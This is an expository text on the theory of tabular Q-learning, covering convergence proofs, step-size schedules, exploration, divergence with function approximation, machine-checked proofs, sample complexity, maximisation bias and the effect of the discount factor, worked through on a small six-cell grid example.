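The argument also requires the errors to stay bounded, which is easy to check with bounded rewards and discounting. If no reward exceeds 10 and no entry exceeds 100 in absolute value, then at γ = 0.9 no sample exceeds 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, so no later entry does either. Tsitsiklis needs a longer proof because he allows unbounded rewards as long as their variance is finite.

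Stochastic approximation was four decades old by then, but the standard results did not apply directly. Tsitsiklis explains that they usually rely on a smooth measure of distance, such as the Euclidean length of the list of errors. The Bellman update is guaranteed to shrink only the largest error. On the six-cell grid with dry ice, suppose every entry is correct except the one for moving right from T2, which is too high by 1. Four moves lead to T2: right from T1, left from T3, up from X, and a bump into the edge at T2. If the program recomputes all entries at once, the entries for these four moves will be too high by 0.9 and the others will be correct. The largest error falls from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean length rises from 1 to 1.8.

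### The original proof as a card game

Watkins and Dayan instead imagine that the agent records each move on a card, listing the starting state, action, reward, next state and step size, and stacks the cards in order. The bottom card holds the table's initial values. The deck defines an artificial MDP, which they call the action-replay process.

To take an action in this process, a player goes through the deck from the top until a card matches the current state and action. The player then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the step size on the card. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and continues from the next state listed there, using only the older cards below it. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial value, and the game ends.

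With a step size of 0.5, the card game replays the five crossings with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, from newest to oldest, and the remaining 1/32 goes to the initial value of 0. The expected reward is 5 + 2.5 − 1.25 + 0.63 + 0.31 = 7.19, which equals the Q-learning estimate. With step sizes of 1/n, each card has a probability of 1/5 and the expected reward is 6. Watkins and Dayan prove in general that the Q-learning table after n moves is the exact optimal solution of the card game with n cards. They then prove that the card game comes to resemble the real MDP as the deck grows, so its solution approaches Q*. Discounting lets them ignore what happens after the player reaches the old, unrepresentative cards.

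Jaakkola and colleagues object that this construction is particular to Q-learning and hides its connection to stochastic approximation. Their theorem also covers temporal-difference learning, a family of methods for predicting returns. Tsitsiklis reads the 1992 proof as implicitly assuming that the schedule of updates does not depend on the agent's experience, which rules out an agent that chooses its actions from its table. His own proof allows such an agent, and it also allows several processors to update parts of the table at once with partly outdated values.

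The card-game argument also works when the learner chooses actions based on its experience. The modern version by Regehr and Ayoub requires only that, whatever has happened before, the next state follows the transition probabilities for the current state and action. Apart from standard background, it uses one theorem from stochastic approximation, a version of a 1951 result by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro.

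### Step sizes that shrink too fast or not at all

Suppose that the nth update of an entry uses the step size 1/(n + 1)². The step sizes sum to only about 0.64. On average, the first update leaves 3/4 of the initial error, the second leaves 8/9 of that, the third leaves 15/16 of what remains, and after n updates the fraction left is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)). This fraction never falls below 1/2, however many updates the agent makes, because the later steps are too small. For moving right from X, where the correct value is 6, an initial value of 0 gives a limit that averages 3 over many runs. An initial value of 20 gives an average limit of 13, although no agent can earn more than 10.

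A constant step size removes the initial error but leaves the noise. The samples for moving right from X have a standard deviation of 8, and with a step size of α the variance of the estimate settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of the samples. The estimate's standard deviation is then about 4.6 for α = 0.5 and 1.8 for α = 0.1, however long the agent learns. This noise can change the agent's decisions, because the ice looks better than the detour whenever the estimate for X exceeds 8.1 (0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, the value of the detour). With α = 0.5, three safe crossings in a row usually raise the estimate above 8.1, and it is above that threshold about half the time.

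In a deterministic grid, the updates have no sampling noise, so a constant step size works. With α = 1, Q-learning is then value iteration on Q-values, with in-place updates in the order the agent visits state-action pairs. A constant step size is also useful when the environment changes. Suppose crossing the ice returns 10 and falling through returns −10, and the ice holds for 100 crossings and then always breaks. With α = 1/n, where n is the number of updates so far, the estimate takes another 100 falls to drop from 10 to 0, whereas with α = 0.5 it takes one.

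Vajjha and colleagues describe the condition on the squares as the most technical of the conditions on step sizes. They note that step sizes that shrink more slowly still lead to convergence in some situations, and do so faster in practice. The schedule 1/√n violates the condition because its squares, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, have an infinite sum. The variance of the estimate for the entry at X still goes to 0 under this schedule, so the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

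### Actions the agent stops trying

An entry that the agent never updates keeps its initial value, so an agent that always takes the greedy action can keep missing a better one. Suppose that all entries start at 0, the step sizes are 1/n, and the agent crosses the ice safely in its first two episodes. The entry for moving right from S is now 4.5 and the entry for moving up is still 0, so the agent goes right again. With p = 0.2, there is a 94% chance that the estimate for the ice stays positive forever, in which case the agent never tries the detour. It then loses 1.89 in expected return in every episode, and it can't detect this loss from its table because the entry for moving up stays at 0.

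The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent chooses each action with a probability of at least 2.5% on every visit to a state. It therefore moves up from S at least once in 40 visits on average, and occasionally a series of random moves takes it along the whole top row. If the agent returns to S after each episode and ε stays constant, it tries all 20 state-action pairs infinitely often with probability 1.

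Programmers often reduce ε over time so that the agent makes fewer random moves, but ε can fall too quickly. Suppose that ε is 1/n in the nth episode, and that the table gives the highest values to moving onto the ice at S and turning back at T1. To reach T2 along the top row, the agent has to make two exploratory moves in a row. The chance of a random move up from S is 1/(4n), which sums to infinity over the episodes, so the agent keeps visiting T1. The chance of going up and then right is only about 1/(16n²), which has a finite sum, so the agent may stop trying the move from T1 to T2 before it has learned the top row's value. It still occasionally reaches T2 by moving up from X, but those visits do not update the entry for moving right from T1.

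### Facts that the state leaves out

The proof needs the noise to average to 0 given everything that has happened so far. This fails if the next state depends on something that the state description omits. Suppose the ice always holds for an agent that comes from S but always breaks under one that comes down from T2, perhaps because it arrives faster. The table has only one entry for moving right from X, so both kinds of crossing update the same value. If three quarters of the crossings start from S, the average sample is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, and if half do, it is 0. Each actual crossing is worth either 10 or −10, so neither average is correct for any of them.

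The entry no longer has a single correct value, and its limit, if it has one, depends on how the agent explores. Adding the previous cell to the state fixes this, because X reached from S and X reached from T2 then have separate entries. Changing the step sizes or collecting more data cannot fix it.

### No discounting and no certain end

At γ = 1, the six-cell grid violates the theorem's last condition, and incorrect initial values such as 20 can persist in Q-learning as they do in value iteration.

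Tsitsiklis weakens the condition. At least one policy must be certain to reach the end from every state, and every policy that isn't must have an infinite expected cost from some state. A charge of 0.1 per move gives the grid this property. Tsitsiklis also requires the table to stay bounded, which he could not derive in general from the other two assumptions. He proves it for problems where no move has a negative cost and the table starts with no negative entries, such as a maze where each step takes time and the exit gives no reward. For other problems, he suggests bringing the table's entries back into a fixed range whenever they grow too large, which requires knowing in advance a range that contains the correct values. For the six-cell grid with the charge, −20 to 20 would be wide enough.

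### Learned values and actual behaviour

The theorem concerns the numbers in the table. According to Regehr and Ayoub, the details of how the agent visits states and chooses actions should not matter, provided that it covers the table well enough. An agent that always moves at random satisfies the conditions. With p = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, its table converges to Q*, but its expected return from S stays at about −0.8. If someone then stopped the learning and switched the agent to the greedy policy, its expected return from S would be 7.29.

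Full coverage even requires bad behaviour. One of the 20 entries is for moving down from X, straight into the pit, and the theorem holds only if the agent does this infinitely often. An ε-greedy agent behaves better than a random one, but as long as ε is constant it keeps making random moves, and the Q-learning values take no account of them. (Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, does include them in its values.)

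As in value iteration, the greedy policy is optimal once the errors are small enough. On the six-cell grid, errors below 0.36 in every entry are sufficient. With probability 1, the errors eventually become this small, but the theorem gives no bound on how many steps this takes. The agent cannot check by comparing its table with Q*, because it doesn't know Q*.

### Why the theorem does not cover neural networks

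The proof tracks the error of each entry separately, which requires a table. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared parameters, so updating one estimate can also change the estimate used as its target.

Q-learning can diverge even when the estimates come from a formula with only one adjustable number, w. Suppose a program estimates the value of moving right as w from T1 and 2w from T2, and ignores the other actions in these cells. The correct values are 8.1 and 9. When the agent moves from T1 to T2, the sample is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which exceeds the estimate w by 0.8w. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises w by 8%. The target also rises by 8%, so repeating the move raises w by another 8%. In a table, updating the estimate for T1 would leave the estimate for T2 unchanged, so the estimate for T1 would approach 0.9 times the estimate for T2.

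Updates from T2 pull w back down, but only frequent ones keep it from growing without limit. Suppose that the entry for T3 is correct, so the sample for T2 is always 9, and that the program makes ten updates from T1 for each one from T2. The ten updates multiply w by 2.16. The eleventh multiplies the result by 0.6 and adds 1.8, so each round multiplies w by about 1.3 and adds 1.8. w grows without limit even though the program updates both cells infinitely often and the rewards are bounded. Step sizes that shrink like 1/n would slow the growth but not stop it.

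If the program updates both cells equally often with shrinking step sizes, w settles at 5.625. The estimates are then 5.625 for T1 and 11.25 for T2, and the program ranks the two cells correctly only by luck. The correct values are 8.1 and 9, and no single value of w can produce both.

Other theorems cover some combinations of formula and task. Linear temporal-difference learning estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features of the state, and it converges when its samples come from following that policy. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) also cites a 2025 result by Liu, Xie and Zhang on Q-learning with weighted sums, for agents whose behaviour changes as they learn. The result shows convergence to a bounded set, which under its assumptions rules out an explosion like the one above but does not guarantee convergence to Q*. Neural networks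 are harder to analyse because their estimates are not weighted sums of fixed features. Regehr and Ayoub mention that a variant of Q-learning with a neural network reached superhuman scores on Atari video games. The evidence for such systems is experimental, and the theorem for tables gives no reason to expect them to converge.

### Machine-checked proofs

Convergence proofs in this field are easy to get wrong. Watkins's first sketch had a gap, and Zhang lists later cases. One is a peer-reviewed 2012 paper with a major result that was later withdrawn in an erratum. Another is a standard textbook with a major gap in its first edition, fixed in the second. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked.

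Formal verification began with planning. Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021), in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to derive the Bellman equation and to prove that an optimal policy exists when γ is below 1. They also verified that, in finite time, value iteration finds a nearly optimal policy and policy iteration finds an optimal one. *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* is a library of verified algorithms for small MDPs in the proof assistant Lean. Users can work with exact fractions, so the verified definitions can also run as programs.

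Learning from samples is harder to formalise because the proof has to deal with probabilities over infinitely long histories. In 2022, Vajjha and colleagues used the Coq proof assistant to prove a theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky published in 1956. The theorem gives general conditions under which a noisy sequence of estimates converges, and Jaakkola and colleagues based their Q-learning proof on a result of this kind. The Coq proof covers a single number, not a whole table, and does not extend to Q-learning itself. According to Zhang, Chevallier proved Dvoretzky's theorem in Isabelle in a 2024 thesis and described a proof for Q-learning as close, but did not complete it.

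Zhang describes his Lean 4 proof as the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges. It assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy under which it can reach any state-action pair from any other, and that its returns to a pair are not limited to multiples of some period longer than one move. The step size after t moves is 1/(t + 2)^ν, where ν lies strictly between 2/3 and 1. Under these conditions, the table converges to Q* with probability 1. A companion theorem covers independent samples and allows any positive step sizes that meet the two conditions on sums.

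These step sizes depend on the total number of moves, not on how often the agent has updated a particular entry. Zhang chose them because practitioners rarely keep a separate count for every entry. This makes the proof harder because it is no longer obvious that the step sizes used for a rarely updated entry add up to infinity. According to Zhang, the earlier plan to derive the result from Dvoretzky's theorem lacked a proof of this.

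The Lean proof also uses its own measure of distance, which raises each entry's error to a high power m, adds the results and takes the mth root. For large m, this is close to the largest error but smooth enough for the standard tools. If the agent updates all 20 entries of a grid equally often and γ is 0.9, Zhang's inequality requires m to be about 600. The proof then uses a theorem by Robbins and David Siegmund about quantities that shrink on average despite random disturbances.

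Zhang began with no knowledge of Lean and finished the project in three months of part-time work, using language models as tutors and search tools. Some steps that mathematicians take for granted took a lot of work. For example, a formula for the expected update several moves ahead, which follows directly from the definition of a Markov chain, required about 1,000 lines of code, a tenth of the total.

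The verified theorem is narrower than those proved on paper. It excludes ν = 1, although Zhang expects the existing written proof of that case to be straightforward to formalise. It also assumes that the agent never ends up in a state it cannot leave. The six-cell grid would fit only if the agent were sent back to S after each episode, which would change the problem and its values. Most importantly, the fixed policy excludes ε-greedy exploration, where the agent's choices depend on the table it is learning. Tsitsiklis's 1994 written proof covers that case, but Zhang expects that a machine-checked version of his own approach would need major changes.

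## How much experience Q-learning needs

The convergence theorem doesn't limit how long Q-learning can take, and with a badly chosen step size it can be too slow for the guarantee to be useful. For example, a single cell that gives a reward of 1 on every move has a value of 10 at γ = 0.9. Q-learning with a step size of 1/n on the nth update, which satisfies the theorem's conditions, starts from 0 and estimates 1, then 1.45, then 1.74. After a million updates, its estimate is about 7.65. Value iteration gets closer in 14 sweeps.

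Learning is slow here even though nothing in this loop is random. With the step size 1/n, the estimate is the plain average of all samples so far, including early ones that the agent computed from a table that was still badly wrong. The second sample is only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, yet it has the same weight as the millionth.

The nth update multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − γ)/n, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1 − γ). Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10^(1/(1 − γ)) times as many updates, which is 100 times as many at γ = 0.5 and ten billion times at γ = 0.9.

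### Slow convergence in larger problems

Szepesvari (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, proved an upper bound on the error of Q-learning for any finite MDP, with step size 1/n for the nth update of each entry. For γ above 1/2, the error after t moves is at most of order 1/t^(R(1 − γ)), where R is the frequency of the least tried state-action pair divided by that of the most tried one. If R(1 − γ) is at least 1/2, the error falls roughly like 1/√t, almost as fast as that of an ordinary average. Uneven exploration makes the bound much worse. If the agent tries one pair four times as often as another, R is at most 0.25, and at γ = 0.9 reducing the bound tenfold takes at least 10⁴⁰ times as many moves. This is only an upper bound, so actual learning may be faster.

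*Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (Devraj and Meyn, 2020) shows that Q-learning with 1/n step sizes has infinite asymptotic variance whenever γ is above 1/2. The asymptotic variance is the limit of n times the mean squared error after n updates. For a plain average of independent samples, it equals the variance of one sample. When the n in the step size counts moves across all state-action pairs, the mean squared error of Q-learning falls no faster than 1/n^(2(1 − γ)), or 1/n^0.2 at γ = 0.9. The proof assumes a single optimal policy, some randomness in the value of the next state, and a fixed exploration policy that can lead from any state-action pair to any other.

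The six-cell grid does not meet the last assumption, because its episodes end. The slow rate does not apply to it either. Under the optimal policy the agent never returns to a cell, so no value depends on itself, and outdated samples lose their influence almost as fast as 1/n. If the agent went back to S after each episode and kept collecting discounted rewards, values would depend on themselves.

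*Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (Meyn, 2023) uses a shortest-path task on a different map with six states. After a million samples each, a thousand runs of standard Q-learning at γ = 0.8 had produced estimates that Meyn calls "worthless". These runs used a step size of 1/n, where n counts all moves, which makes learning even slower than keeping a separate count for each entry. If 20 entries start with the same error and are updated in turn, a million moves at γ = 0.8 remove little more than a tenth of that error. Separate counts helped in Meyn's example, but convergence remained very slow.

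### Larger steps

Devraj and Meyn prove that dividing the step size 1/n by 1 − γ, to give 1/((1 − γ)n), makes the asymptotic variance finite. The schedule 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) has the same long-run variance and never exceeds 1. In the one-state loop, it reduces the error after n updates to exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) of its initial value. At γ = 0.9, the error first falls tenfold after 90 updates, compared with about five billion for the step size 1/n.

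Larger steps make the estimates noisier. For moving right from X on the six-cell grid, the samples never depend on the table, so the plain average is the best choice. The rescaled schedule at γ = 0.9 gives an estimate with about 5.3 times the variance of the plain average, so the agent needs about 5.3 times as many crossings for the same accuracy.

With a constant step size, the error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the step size, as Chen, Maguluri and colleagues (2021) show in *A Lyapunov Theory for Finite-Sample Guarantees of Asynchronous Q-Learning and TD-Learning Variants*. A programmer who wants a more accurate table therefore has to choose a smaller step and wait longer.

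The learner can also take steps larger than 1/n, such as 1/n^0.85, and average the successive tables. In theory, this achieves the smallest possible asymptotic variance, but according to Meyn, it fails on the six-state example at large discount factors.

Much of the error that shrinks slowly doesn't affect decisions. When γ is close to 1, every Q* value contains the same large constant, the average reward per move divided by 1 − γ, and errors in this constant do not change the greedy policy. Relative Q-learning, which Devraj and Meyn introduced, avoids estimating the constant by subtracting a multiple of a reference value from every sample. In the one-state loop, subtracting 0.9 times the current estimate turns the sample into 1 + 0.9Q − 0.9Q = 1, so the first update is exactly right. The new target is 1 instead of 10, but if there were several actions, their ranking would be the same.

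Devraj and Meyn prove that the asymptotic variance of relative Q-learning stays bounded as γ approaches 1, but they only conjecture a matching bound for a finite number of samples. In Meyn's plots for γ = 0.999 and γ = 0.9999, relative Q-learning converges very quickly on the six-state example. Ordinary Q-learning with a smaller step size also converges quickly there if one ignores errors common to all entries.

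### How many samples are enough

A sample-complexity result states how many samples an algorithm needs in the worst case to reach a given accuracy. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled the question for synchronous Q-learning. In this version, a simulator supplies one random next state for every state-action pair, and the algorithm then updates the whole table at once. The number of samples is of order

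|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and ε the largest error allowed in any entry, for rewards between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and the guarantee holds with high probability. Halving ε takes four times as many samples, as for any average. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 10,000 times as many.

The result holds for the rescaled step size and for a suitably small constant step size. For the plain step size 1/n, the bounds that Li and colleagues list grow exponentially with the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Earlier bounds for better step sizes contained the fifth power of the horizon.

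The number of samples the best possible algorithm needs grows with only the third power of the planning horizon, so Q-learning needs 10 times as many samples at γ = 0.9 and 100 times as many at γ = 0.99. One way to reach the third power is to estimate the transition probabilities from the samples and then plan with them. Szepesvari had earlier noted that such a learner converges faster than Q-learning, and that more computation between samples speeds it up further. Another way is variance-reduced Q-learning, which uses large batches of samples to evaluate a fixed reference table and then learns only the differences from it.

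These worst-case results can greatly overestimate the number of samples an easy problem needs. On the six-cell grid, rewards range from −10 to 10, so an error of 1 corresponds to ε = 0.05 on the theorem's scale. With 20 state-action pairs and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 80 million samples even if the constants are ignored. But 256 crossings with p = 0.2 are enough to estimate the value of moving right from X to within 1 in about 95% of runs. Meyn considers current bounds of this kind very loose and prefers to compare algorithms by their asymptotic variance.

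### Maximisation bias

Li and colleagues prove that when each state has only one action, the experience needed for the same kind of learning grows only with the third power of the planning horizon. The extra factor with several actions comes from taking the maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The larger estimate is −1 only if both are −1, which happens a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, even though neither estimate is biased.

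The effect is large on the six-cell grid when the agent has little data. Suppose p = 0.2, γ = 0.9, the values of all other cells are correct, and the agent has tried each action in X once. A successful move gives a sample of +10 for right, 8.1 for up and 6.56 for left. A fall gives −10, as does every move down. The largest of the four samples averages 9.43, but the best action is worth only 6. An agent that steps onto the ice from S copies this excess into its estimate for S, which makes the ice look better than the detour.

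Li and colleagues use an MDP with four states to prove that this bias increases the number of samples Q-learning needs. In the critical state, two identical actions each give a reward of 1 and usually lead back to the same state, but sometimes lead to a state where the reward is always 0. Each time the agent returns to the critical state, it feeds the overestimate back into its own estimates. At γ = 0.9, if the maximum is too high by b on average, the estimated value of the state settles about 7.5b too high. The bias still disappears in the limit, because the estimates become accurate.

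Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, uses two tables, A and B, that learn from different samples. After each move, the agent picks one of the tables at random and updates it. If it picks A, it uses A to choose the best next action and B to evaluate that action:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) )

Here a* is the action with the highest value in s′ according to table A. In the example with two worthless actions, the estimate in B is independent of a lucky +1 in A, so its expected value is 0, which is correct.

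Double Q-learning needs twice the memory of ordinary Q-learning, and each table receives only about half the updates. It can also underestimate the best action's value, because the action with the highest value in table A isn't always the best one. In cell X, where the true value is 6, the expected estimate is 5.63 with one sample per action in each table, compared with 8.8 for a single table that averages both samples. As of 2021, however, Li and colleagues considered it unclear whether double Q-learning needs fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning in general.

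### Learning from one trajectory

An agent without a simulator learns from one continuous trajectory and cannot try every action equally often. For this case, Li and colleagues prove that the number of moves needed is at most of order

1 / (μ(1 − γ)⁴ε²) + t / (μ(1 − γ))

μ is the long-run share of the agent's moves that go to its least tried state-action pair. The mixing time t is roughly the number of moves after which the agent's position no longer depends on where it started. The first term is the synchronous formula with 1/μ in place of the number of pairs. The second term is the number of extra moves needed at the start, which hardly depends on the accuracy required. The theorem assumes that the agent explores by a fixed policy, so it does not cover ε-greedy exploration based on a changing table.

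If the agent moves at random on the six-cell grid with p = 0.2 and returns to S after each episode, it makes each of the four moves from T3 once in 54 moves on average. With equal coverage it would make each once in 20, so the uneven coverage makes the first term 2.7 times as large. The earlier bound by Chen and colleagues contained the fifth power of the planning horizon and the third power of 1/μ, so the same difference in coverage would have multiplied that bound by about 20.

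*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the theory, still gives the fourth power for both versions of Q-learning. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, keeps it in the main term but lowers the experience needed at the start to order t/μ for exploration that isn't periodic. Peng also proves a lower bound on the experience that exploration requires. The bound holds for a very broad class of step-size schedules, so tuning the step size cannot remove this requirement.

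### Ten tries on the ice

Even in a small problem, a learner with little experience can easily choose the wrong route. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.2 on the six-cell grid, the detour is worth 7.29 from S and the ice only 5.4. A learner that has the correct value for the detour but estimates the ice by averaging its crossings will prefer the ice if it has fallen in fewer than 9.5% of them.

| Crossings | Falls that still favour the ice | Learners who choose the ice |
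|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10.7% |
| 11 | 0 or 1 | 32.2% |
| 20 | 0 or 1 | 6.9% |
| 50 | up to 4 | 1.8% |
| 100 | up to 9 | 0.2% |

More data helps in the long run, but one more crossing can increase the share of learners that choose the wrong route. After ten crossings, the 10.7% of learners that have never fallen choose it. After eleven, that share triples, because learners that have fallen only once now choose it too.

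An agent that has been lucky on the ice soon corrects its overestimate of the icy route, because it keeps crossing and each crossing gives it a new sample. After ten safe crossings, two falls usually make it switch to the detour, and on average both happen within ten more crossings.

An agent that has been unlucky avoids the ice and so collects little evidence that it was wrong. With p = 0.2 this does no harm, since the detour is better anyway. But if p is only 0.05, the ice is worth 8.1 from S, and the agent should cross it. If it falls on its first crossing, it needs ten safe crossings in a row before the average favours the ice again. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, an agent that takes the detour steps onto the ice in only about one episode in 20, from S or from T2. Ten more crossings therefore take about 200 episodes, even if it always tries to move right from X, and longer if ε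 is smaller. The agent loses 0.81 in expected return each time it takes the detour.

### Q-learning for average reward

For tasks that never end, the rate of learning without discounting was an open question for a long time. Chen and Nanda (2025) give what they describe as the first finite-time guarantee for the final table of average-reward Q-learning on a single trajectory, in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*. Their basic algorithm is ordinary Q-learning with γ = 1 and a step size that depends on how often the agent has updated each entry. The entries may grow without limit, as they do in the one-state loop, but the differences between them converge to the correct values. After k moves, the mean squared error in these differences is of order 1/k, up to logarithmic factors. A second version keeps the entries bounded by subtracting the midpoint between the largest and smallest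 entries after each update, and it learns at the same rate.

Both versions need separate counts for each entry. With one shared step size, average-reward Q-learning usually converges to the wrong differences. For example, an agent might have one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 2, and take the first action nine times as often as the second. The first action's entry then rises faster because the agent updates it more often, and it settles 7 above the better action's entry, so the greedy policy is wrong. With separate counts, the better action correctly ends up ahead by 1. Discounted Q-learning doesn't have this problem, because its correct entries don't change on average, however often the agent updates them.

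The 1/k rate also requires a large enough step size. For a step size of a/(N + h), where N is the number of times the entry has been updated and a and h are constants, a must exceed a threshold. Below that threshold, the guaranteed rate can be arbitrarily slow, much as in discounted Q-learning with the step size 1/n.

Chen and Nanda assume that a full update with known transition probabilities shrinks the span of the error by a factor β below 1. This holds if any two state-action pairs have some possible next state in common. It fails on the restarting six-cell grid, because the agent can stand still in different cells. The number of samples needed is of order

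|S|³|A|³ / (μ²(1 − β)⁵ε²)

The dependence on ε is the best possible, but Chen and Nanda think the other factors can probably be improved. If all state-action pairs are visited equally often, μ is 1/(|S||A|), so the bound grows with the fifth power of the number of pairs.

Two papers from January 2026 continue this work. *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) criticizes several recent guarantees for simply assuming a contraction, and aims for the same dependence on ε by a new method. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) also covers federated learning, in which several agents learn separately and combine their results.

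## How the discount factor changes the best policy

Lowering γ speeds up both value iteration and Q-learning, but it can also change which policy is best, so the policy they find may not be the best one for the original problem.

### Three reasons to discount

One reason to discount future rewards is a preference for receiving them sooner. For a contest winner choosing between $60,000 now and $1,000 a year, the rate of inflation determines the discount factor γ.

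The discount factor γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the episode continues after each move. Suppose that delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, but the agent's battery fails with probability 1 − γ after every move. The agent then collects the reward for its first move with certainty, for its second with probability γ, for its third with probability γ², and so on. Its expected total reward is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, the same formula as the discounted return. The battery lasts 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) moves on average, so the planning horizon is now the average length of an episode.

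The average return is the same whether γ represents a preference for earlier rewards or the probability that the battery survives each move, but the returns in individual episodes differ. With γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the top row of the six-cell grid gets a discounted return of 7.29 every time if γ represents a preference. If γ is the battery's survival probability, the agent gets 10 in 72.9% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Using a single γ also assumes that the battery is equally likely to fail after every move. If some moves drain it faster, the risk of failure belongs in the transition probabilities, like the risk of falling into the pit.

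The third reason is mathematical convenience. With γ below 1, endless sums of bounded rewards are finite and each sweep of value iteration shrinks the largest error. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that in some applications γ is just an artificial parameter that makes an algorithm converge or reduces the noise in its estimates. They add that choosing γ for a particular application is known to be difficult.

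The equations are the same in all three cases, so a programmer can't tell from them whether γ may be changed. If γ represents inflation or a failing battery, it has a correct value.

### Where the best policy switches

A corridor with an exit at each end shows how γ affects a decision:

| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exit, +1 | start | | | exit, +10 |

An agent at B can go left and collect 1 on its first move, or go right and collect 10 on its third. The larger reward is worth 10γ² at B, which equals 1 when γ = √0.1, or about 0.316. The agent should go left if γ is below this value and right if it is above. From C and D, the large exit is better at any γ above 0, so γ affects the decision only at B.

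More generally, if one reward is R times as large as another and lies d moves further away, the agent is indifferent at γ = (1/R)^(1/d). For a reward ten times as large, this threshold is 0.316 for two extra moves, 0.794 for ten and 0.977 for a hundred. The planning horizons at these thresholds are about 1.5, 4.9 and 44 moves, so a large reward can influence the agent from well beyond its planning horizon. (On the six-cell grid the threshold also depends on the ice. With p = 0.2, the detour becomes the better route when γ exceeds about 0.775.)

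Near a threshold, the two policies have almost the same value, so choosing the wrong one loses little value if the same γ is used to judge the result. Under a different γ, the loss can be large. An agent that plans with γ = 0.3 takes the small exit, but at γ = 0.9 that exit is worth 1 and the large exit is worth 8.1, a loss of 7.1.

Raising γ can also change the best policy, and raising it further can change it back. In an example by Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent can take a reward of 1 immediately, or wait for a reward of 6 on the second move followed by a loss of 8 on the third. Waiting is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only if γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. Below that range, the reward of 6 is discounted too heavily to justify waiting, while above it the loss is large enough, even after discounting, to make waiting worth less than 1.

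There is no limit to how many times the best policy can change as the discount factor increases. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of thresholds, placed anywhere between 0 and 1, there is a problem where the optimal policy alternates between two policies at exactly those thresholds. The rewards along a single chain of states are enough to produce this, with no randomness.

### Staying or leaving

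Suppose that on every move an agent can either stay where it is and collect a reward of 1, or leave with a reward of 100 and end the episode. Staying forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which exceeds the 100 from leaving immediately if γ is above 0.99. Leaving later is no better than the better of these two options, because its value is a weighted average of theirs.

Staying is worth 50 at γ = 0.98, so the agent leaves at once, but it is worth 200 at γ = 0.995, so the agent never leaves. The rewards and available moves are the same in both cases. Raising γ to make a robot plan further ahead may therefore also prevent it from ever finishing.

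If the exit reward is E, where E is at least 1, the threshold for γ is 1 − 1/E. If the exit reward is 0, the agent stays for any value of γ. If the reward for staying is −1 per move instead of 1, the agent leaves and takes the exit reward of 100 for any value of γ.

### Blackwell optimality

When a problem has no natural discount factor, one option is to look for a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one. The Blackwell-optimal policy is to take the large exit in the corridor and to stay in the last example.

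Setting γ to 1 would not have the same effect, because bumping into the edge at S on the six-cell grid would then tie with starting the detour. The long-run average reward per move has a similar weakness, because rewards earned in a finite time don't affect it. In the corridor, every policy has an average of 0, since the agent earns nothing after it leaves. Blackwell-optimal policies also have the highest possible average reward, but a policy with the highest average reward isn't always Blackwell optimal.

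The existence proof uses the fact that the Bellman equations for a fixed policy are linear. Solving them gives the value of each state as a ratio of two polynomials in γ, such as 10γ² or 1/(1 − γ). The difference between the values of two policies at a state is also such a ratio, so unless it is 0 for every γ, it is 0 at only finitely many values of γ. A finite MDP has finitely many states and policies, so there is a largest γ at which any of these differences reaches 0. Above that γ, the ranking of the policies at each state stays the same, and a policy that is optimal at one discount factor is optimal at all the others below 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) also notes that the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

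The proof fails when there are infinitely many states. In an endless corridor where the nth exit is n moves away and gives a reward of n, the ninth and tenth exits tie for best at γ = 0.9, and the 99th and 100th tie at γ = 0.99. The best exit is farther away for higher γ, so no policy is optimal for every γ close to 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. If this value is known, solving an ordinary discounted problem with a higher γ gives a Blackwell-optimal policy. The existing specialised algorithms for finding such policies are so complicated that Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation.

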